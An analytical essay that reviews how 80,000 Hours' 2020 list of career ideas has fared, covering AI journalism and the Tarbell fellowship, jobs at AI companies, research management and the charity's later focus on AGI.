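The agreements, Altman's apology and the change of policy are all on record. The claim that Piper's articles caused the change is an inference, but a strong one, because Altman was responding directly to the reporting and the company moved so fast. Altman said that staff had already been revising the exit paperwork for about a month, so OpenAI might have softened its terms for future leavers anyway. It seems less likely that the company would have contacted former employees.

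The effect on safety is much less certain. In June, current and former employees warned that OpenAI was not doing enough to control the dangers of AI, which Bennett and Hudgins (2024) covered for *PBS News Hour*. The release may have made it easier for former staff to speak, but some might have spoken regardless.

Piper's investigation strongly supports the case for journalism in Koehler's entry. It isn't evidence that the list influenced anyone, because Piper was at Vox before the list existed and Koehler had pointed readers to an interview with Piper about the job.

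### An essay and a government taskforce

The second case began in April 2023, when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI, published an essay in the *Financial Times* about the race to build "God-like AI". Hogarth argued that a few companies were competing to create something potentially very dangerous without enough oversight, and that governments should step in. The essay was one of the newspaper's most-read articles of the year. In June the British government appointed Hogarth to chair its new taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November.

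The essay probably doesn't explain how the taskforce began, because the government had announced plans for it in March 2023, a month before the essay appeared, to build up Britain's own abilities in AI. ChatGPT had also been out since November 2022, and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had made headlines in March. Advocates of AI journalism often make stronger claims for the essay. One Tarbell employee wrote in early 2025 that it had reportedly played an important part in creating the political will for the taskforce.

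The essay could still have influenced who ran the taskforce and what it worked on. Under Hogarth, the taskforce concentrated on the risks of the most advanced models, which is close to what he had asked for in the essay. This effect is plausible and important, but it is inferred from the sequence of events and Hogarth's appointment. Hogarth was also an established investor with good contacts, so a new reporter could not expect the same result from an equally good article.

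### The Tarbell fellowship

In early 2025 Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at *The Economist*, estimated that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time, and roughly 100 more part-time. Hashim works for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that raises money to increase those numbers. The estimate is rough and now out of date, partly because of Tarbell's own work.

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022. Its main programme trains journalists for about three months and then pays for them to work in a newsroom for nine. The intake grew from 7 fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, nearly as many people as Hashim estimated were working full-time in the field. The Tarbell Center said in a funding appeal that it planned 20 places for 2026, five of them for senior journalists. That cohort was due to start in newsrooms in September 2026 and stay until May 2027.

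The fellowship's pay has risen quickly from the $50,000 offered in early 2025. Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (2025) advertised $60,000 to $80,000, or up to $110,000 for senior fellows. For 2027–28, Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. The median American journalist earned $48,370 in 2021, though many of Tarbell's partner newsrooms are in expensive cities such as New York, London and San Francisco.

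Koehler's warning about competition has proved correct. When Tarbell advertised for staff in October 2025, the duties included vetting more than 2,000 applications. With 20 places, about one applicant in a hundred would succeed. Paid positions, and perhaps editors with money to spend, therefore seem scarcer than people who want to write about AI. A donor who funds another place may add more than an applicant who narrowly beats the runner-up for an existing one.

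By September 2025 Tarbell had made 25 early-career placements, and 42% of the alumni of its full-time fellowship had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had extended their placements with Tarbell funding, or had left journalism. People good enough to be chosen might have found such jobs anyway, so the 42% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what happened to applicants who narrowly missed a place. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said in a comment on the Tarbell Center's appeal that its reporters tended to be better prepared than their senior colleagues and made far fewer factual errors. Hobbhahn was explaining a recommendation to give Tarbell $10,000, so the comment is not neutral, but it draws on direct experience of being interviewed by Tarbell's reporters.

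Mowshowitz was less sure that the field needed the money. In a November 2025 review on Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page, part of a database of AI safety grants, he wrote that there was more technology reporting every day and wondered whether people trying to do it even needed fellowships. He was still content for Tarbell to receive more funding.

### Should funders favour reporters who take AGI seriously?

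The Tarbell employee who praised Hogarth's essay also complained that many outlets dismissed talk of AGI (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people) as marketing hype. A reader replied that it would be a "huge mistake" to make support for AI journalism depend on views about AGI. The reader argued that scepticism about rapid progress was legitimate, and that excluding it would make coverage less accurate and drive away people who worried about AI's present harms and might otherwise be allies. The employee accepted much of this, but still thought that most articles either repeated what AI companies said or rejected it entirely. Another commenter said the real fault was failing to give reasons, and that an article could be excellent whether it argued that an explosion in AI abilities was imminent or that the whole thing was nonsense.

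That seems the right test for a funder to apply. A funder can reasonably expect a reporter to read the technical evidence and talk to people on several sides, without expecting any particular conclusion about when AGI will arrive.

Tarbell's stated policy is close to this. In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, staff member sawyer (2025) wrote that it was "not an advocacy org" and often funded reporting that its staff disagreed with. The staff were probably wrong about some things, sawyer reasoned, and would never find out if they supported only people who agreed with them. Trust was another reason, because if Tarbell placed reporters worried about extinction at every outlet and made them write about it, critics would accuse it of manipulating journalism, and sawyer thought the critics would be right. Editors were also far more interested in ordinary AI stories.

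Tarbell does take some positions, though. In its funding appeal, the Tarbell Center listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI among the causes of poor coverage, and said it wanted newsrooms to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change. Most of its money also comes from one side of the debate. Manifund counts about $26 million in grants since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

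NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC that Tarbell was paying the story's author. Tarbell's funders included the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned. After the complaint, NBC quietly added a disclosure. Crosson replied that Tarbell kept a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings.

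The institute's recorded gift of $150,000 is less than 1% of Tarbell's funding, and OpenAI complained about who had paid for the story, not about errors in it. But readers should have had the disclosure from the start. Tani found that fellows had produced real scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Tani still advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an ideological outsider when trust in the media was at a record low. Semafor, where Tani works, had briefly taken a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

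There is little evidence that the money biases coverage. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a review of articles by the 2025 fellows, found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But it counted stories about deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which reporters everywhere write about, and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether Tarbell changed the coverage or only funded more of it.

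In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that the first grants were $250,000 for an NPR reporting team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. Recipients make all the editorial decisions, but Tarbell can still influence what the public hears about by setting the priority subjects, which include investigations of frontier AI companies and their lobbying.

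AI companies are spending on the media too. OpenAI committed another $10 million, half of it in product credits, to a fellowship programme for AI in local newsrooms (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). It also bought the technology talk show TBPN, reportedly for more than $100 million. Other funders reject the outlook of both camps. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit, criticised "inevitability and extinction narratives" in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, and announced up to $25,000 each for nine reporters investigating AI's present effects. Having several funders who disagree probably protects coverage better than one funder's promise to be neutral, but the Pulitzer Center's nine grants total at most $225,000, less than Tarbell gave to a single show.

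## Supporting roles, the remaining ideas and the later rankings

Koehler's 2020 list also covered jobs at AI companies outside model-building and policy. People in these jobs might recruit researchers who care about safety, publicize the company's safety work to try to change the culture around AI, set up procedures that make research teams consider social effects, or run operations for the safety team. Koehler thought jobs in strategy, ethics and communications looked promising, and that some could prepare people for AI policy. But *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths* warned that some of these jobs might have only "a veneer of contributing to AI safety".

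The charity's later advice is much more cautious. In June 2023 it published *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review of such jobs, which it revised heavily in August 2024. In the first version's summary, the charity wrote that "many roles" had high potential for reducing risks. In the revised version it changed this to "some roles", and its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". Koehler (2024) explained that events since the first version had made the charity more concerned. In that time OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, and several senior safety staff had resigned, reportedly after OpenAI failed to give them the computing power it had promised.

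The charity mainly worries that most jobs at these companies help them build powerful AI sooner, which leaves everyone less time to make it safe. It counts marketing, communications, fundraising, sales and most operations work among these jobs, and advises people to avoid them unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about its success. That undercuts much of the 2020 entry. The charity now thinks communications work does only as much good as the company it promotes, and that a wish to influence the culture "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. It still thinks running operations for a safety team is useful.

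80,000 Hours rejects the argument that taking a harmful job makes no difference because someone else would do it anyway. It says the person who gets the offer is probably better than the runner-up, and so would do the harmful work better. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, and that doing harmful work yourself goes against common-sense morality. The talent shortage seems a stronger argument than the comparison with the runner-up. Someone only slightly better than the runner-up would add little harm, just as they would add little good in a useful job. But if a company can't find enough people, each recruit adds to the total work done.

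### Should the job board list OpenAI?

In July 2024, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that the charity should stop listing the company's jobs, citing its broken promise of computing power, the exit agreements that Kelsey Piper had exposed, and a former OpenAI board member's account of Altman misleading the board. Raemon accepted that some people might do useful work at OpenAI, but thought that this took unusual skill and a good understanding of the company, and that a public job board couldn't select for these.

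Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that a listing was not an endorsement. Barnes had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, and had cut the company's listings to information security and direct safety work. Barnes reasoned that even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world is better off if the models don't leak. As recently as February 2024, the charity had also defended listing non-safety jobs at AI companies.

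Raemon then asked how Barnes would recognise a fake safety job. Raemon thought there was about a 60% chance that one OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher was for work on making models more capable. Barnes trusted OpenAI's descriptions of its teams more than Raemon did, but said it would count against a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or changed its stated goal to put less weight on safety. Raemon answered that a company that had already broken a public commitment did not deserve this much trust.

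This was Koehler's worry about a veneer, applied to a particular vacancy. Barnes's test is fair because anyone can check whether a research team publishes, but a recruit might spend a year on the wrong work before the team fails it. The test also helps little with the jobs on Koehler's list, because recruiters and project managers don't publish research. The choice of listings affects where people work. After surveying 91 organisations, 80,000 Hours reported in March 2026 that it had learned of about 181 new placements attributable to the job board.

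By late 2026, 80,000 Hours was asking people already working at frontier AI companies to reconsider their work. In *It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work* (2026), Robert Wiblin argued that purely commercial work needed ever less help, that speeding up AI looked worse than before, and that new opportunities had opened up elsewhere. He also wanted more staff to argue openly for higher standards. So the charity still advises some people to change a company from within, though now more through dissent than by publicising what the company does well.

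### An assistant's tenth

Koehler's case for working as a personal assistant is that some people achieve far more than average but spend much of their time on administration, and an assistant who makes one of them 10% more productive has a tenth of that person's impact. If a researcher would do 100 units of good a year alone and 110 with help, for example, the assistant would get credit for the extra 10.

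That is correct only if the researcher would otherwise have had no assistant. Suppose the next-best candidate would have added 6. The researcher then achieves 110 with the better assistant and 106 with the other, so the better assistant's counterfactual difference is 4. If the better assistant could make a counterfactual difference of 5 in another job, they should take that job instead.

The value of the job also depends on whose time the assistant saves. The same percentages give a gain of 40 units if the researcher does 1,000 units of good, and no gain if the researcher's work turns out to be useless.

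An increase of 10% is at least plausible. A researcher who spends 30 hours a week on research and 20 on administration needs only three more hours of research to reach it, if those hours are as productive as the rest. But there is little evidence for the figure. 80,000 Hours' *Become an executive assistant for someone doing especially high-impact work* repeats it on the basis of a "shallow investigation". A research assistant who worked with the philosopher Toby Ord on *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, estimated very roughly that the work had added 5–25% to the book's impact and freed 10–33% of Ord's time. The assistant was judging their own work, which included helping with the book itself as well as saving Ord time.

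### Research managers and the choice of direction

Koehler said research managers help an institution prioritise projects and coordinate its research, fundraising and communications. A reader objected that heads of research can shape an organisation's entire research agenda, which is very different from enabling other people's work. The reader expected this to be true of Jade Leung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

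A made-up example shows how much a manager's choice of project could matter. Ten researchers each do 10 units of good, for a total of 100. A manager who makes them all 10% more productive adds 10 units, while one who moves them to a project on which each does 20 units adds 100. Moving them to a useless project would lose 100 units.

Koehler agreed that setting strategy could plausibly do more good, and promised to clarify the entry. The reader later replied that it looked unchanged. 80,000 Hours eventually adopted the point in *Research management*, a career review first published in October 2021. The review includes helping to set strategy, but adds that the managers who do this have usually been researchers themselves.

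Demand for these managers has grown. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports the views of Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS. Research managers were hard to find because the job requires management experience, strong people skills and some familiarity with AI safety research, and because most people who care about AI safety would rather do the research. A good manager does not have to be a great researcher, and former project managers and executive coaches can do well.

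In July 2026 80,000 Hours published a wider review of jobs that help AI safety organisations grow. In two surveys, organisations said they had most trouble filling senior posts in management and operations. One nonprofit planned to expand from about 40 staff to 80 within a year. The review covers research managers and chiefs of staff. A chief of staff may run a chief executive's inbox but also take over whole projects, such as a hiring round. The job is a more senior version of the assistant role in Koehler's list.

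A shortage makes each recruit matter more. If the employer has no acceptable second candidate, the assistant in the earlier example adds the full 10 units instead of 4. But experienced managers often apply for these posts and are rejected early because they seem to know too little about AI safety. One expert told the charity they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. So good managers can't assume that employers are short of people like them. The shortage may also be brief, since the 2018 shortage of operations managers eased within a year.

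### History, rising powers and wider policy

Koehler hoped historians would study how societies progress, collapse or change their values. Open Philanthropy had commissioned its own research on the history of philanthropy because it found little existing work that met its needs. A reader suggested more subjects, including past efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and how often predictions of catastrophe had come true. In the reader's experience, people in effective altruism with no background in history wrote short analyses, others perhaps based big decisions on them, and nobody followed up in more depth. Koehler added a link to the reader's suggestions.

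The main obstacle was that academic jobs in history are scarce. As alternatives, 80,000 Hours suggested two Oxford research groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024, and the Global Priorities Institute, which closed in 2025.

The charity already recommended expertise on China, and the case for specialists on other powerful countries, such as Russia or India, was much the same. One reader proposed specialising in countries that might become important in 20 to 50 years, such as Indonesia. People in such careers seem to have most of their influence in their forties and fifties, and someone who began early might be one of very few experts when governments needed them. But there would be few jobs in the meantime. Koehler found the argument compelling but asked whether anyone could predict the balance of power that far ahead.

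Russia's importance didn't depend on such a prediction. In 80,000 Hours' *A Ukraine ceasefire could accidentally set Europe up for a wider war* (2026), Samuel Charap, a Russia specialist at RAND, argued that a fragile ceasefire could draw Russia's European neighbours into a new conflict. His work shows how expertise on Russia can be relevant to the risk of a major war, though it isn't evidence that the field needs many newcomers.

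Koehler's entry on policy outside AI and biosecurity covered several possibilities, including protecting elections, reducing extreme climate risks, promoting peace and giving future generations more representation. The charity has since separately reviewed some related careers, including those in diplomacy, nuclear weapons and US electoral politics. It now offers less help to people who want to work on voting reform or climate policy than to those who want to join a US election campaign.

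### Founding, funding and exploring

Koehler was wary of nonprofit entrepreneurship. Most new organisations struggle, they take money and staff from existing ones, and a bad first attempt can put others off a problem. Koehler therefore advised people to work on a problem first and to start an organisation only if they found a gap that no existing one could fill.

The charity has since become much keener on people founding new organisations. In January 2026 it reported that AI safety had a shortage of founders and plenty of money available. Later that year Luke Muehlhauser, who leads grantmaking on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that many missing institutions could attract substantial funding if someone built them. Muehlhauser helps decide where such money goes, so his statement is good evidence that founders can get grants. That answers Koehler's worry about taking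 money from other groups, but not the worry about staff, because new organisations also need experienced managers and existing ones already can't find enough.

Koehler also suggested using existing skills to help the effective altruism community, for example by giving legal advice, promoting books or organising a student group, but admitted that 80,000 Hours might be biased here. People could do some of this part-time, so it was easier to try than most of the other options. The charity still recommends building the movement, but it now emphasises building the field of AI safety more. In a 2026 review, it argued that an hour of good work of this kind can enable many hours of direct work, and that too few people do it because they prefer to work on the problem themselves.

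The long-term philanthropic fund would have invested money for a century or more, in case the best opportunities to do good lay far in the future. Koehler knew of few if any financial vehicles that could reliably last that long and keep to their purpose. Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give, was exploring how to set one up. By September 2025 the charity described the path more loosely, as helping philanthropists invest for the "medium- to long-term future, or whenever the time is right". Such a long-lived fund is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' current view that AI may transform the world within a few years. If that is right, money spent now on making the change go well could do far more good than the same money spent in a century.

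The last idea was to explore a neglected problem by learning about it, meeting the few people working on it, and publishing the findings. Koehler thought even a disappointing result would be useful because it would save others time. Robert Long's work on whether AI systems could be conscious is a recent example. Long founded Eleos AI to study the question, and 80,000 Hours reported in early 2026 that it had three staff. 80,000 Hours now lists the moral status of digital minds among its "emerging priorities", so a small field can gain recognition. There is no sign that Koehler's list prompted Long's work.

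### From a broad list to a focus on AGI

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (April 2025) announced that the charity would focus on helping the world manage the arrival of AGI, which it thought could plausibly come within a few years, while there was still time to influence laws and norms. It would keep its old pages online but do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI. The charity called this a bet that might not pay off, and acknowledged that other problems would become more neglected as a result.

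The new strategy makes the charity's later rankings harder to interpret. A career may have dropped out because the charity reconsidered it and thought less of it, or because nobody reconsidered it. The second explanation seems more likely for history and emerging powers, which are mostly outside the area the charity now studies.

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours ranked eleven paths by expected impact, assuming equal personal fit. Information security came fourth and AI hardware fifth, behind AI policy, technical AI safety and preventing pandemics. Research management, public communication, jobs at AI companies and the philanthropic fund were in a second, unranked group. The historian's page was further down, among reviews, some of which the charity warned were "a little out of date".

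The list changed again in June 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* marks six paths as "key bottlenecks": AI safety fieldbuilding, grantmaking, pandemic prevention, US electoral politics, scaling organisations, and technical governance, which connects technical expertise with policy. None of the six is just one of Koehler's ideas renamed, although research managers and chiefs of staff do help organisations grow. The table shows what had become of all fourteen ideas.

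| Idea in 2020 | On the June 2026 list? | Other status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Historian of large trends | No | Older page still online |
| Specialist on Russia or India | No | Older page, now about emerging powers, still online |
| AI hardware | Yes | Also in the website menu in November |
| Information security | Yes, as AI security | Also in the November menu |
| Public intellectual | Yes, as public thought leadership | Review still based on a shallow investigation |
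| Journalism | Yes | Also in the November menu |
| Policy outside AI and biological risk | In part, through diplomacy, nuclear weapons, Congress and elections | Older general page still online |
| Research manager or personal assistant | Research management only | July review covers research managers and chiefs of staff |
| Formal verification | No | Older page still online |
| Meeting a need in effective altruism | Yes, as effective altruism fieldbuilding | Also in the November menu |
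| Founding a nonprofit | Yes, as founding new organisations | Also in the November menu |
| Non-technical jobs at AI companies | No | Review still online, with the verdict "it's complicated" |
| Long-term philanthropic fund | No | Older page still online |
| Exploring a neglected problem | No | Older page still online |

80,000 Hours has mostly added to the list since June. By August it had published several reviews that the June page had marked as "coming soon", including those on AI security and technical governance. By November it was also promoting grantmaking for AI safety in its site-wide menu, and late that month it published a review of AI safety work in national security. The menu omits research management and public communication, but it is only a selection and links to further reviews, so the charity hasn't necessarily dropped them.

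The job board has narrowed too. In July 2026 it stopped advertising mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours explained in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that experienced people could probably do much more good by working on AI. The board would still list junior posts in those areas, mainly because they build career capital useful for later work on AI. About 88% of its users since the 2025 change of strategy had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI. The job-board manager admitted that the decision could be wrong and linked to other boards for people seeking other work.

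One objection was that some people are better suited to other problems. The manager replied that fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on the problem, since every field needs operations, strategy and communications staff. Many skills do transfer between fields, but the charity's review that month described experienced managers failing to get AI safety jobs because they lacked knowledge of the field. Someone who has spent fifteen years running health programmes may have to learn a lot before an AI safety organisation will hire them, and might do more good in the meantime by staying where they are.
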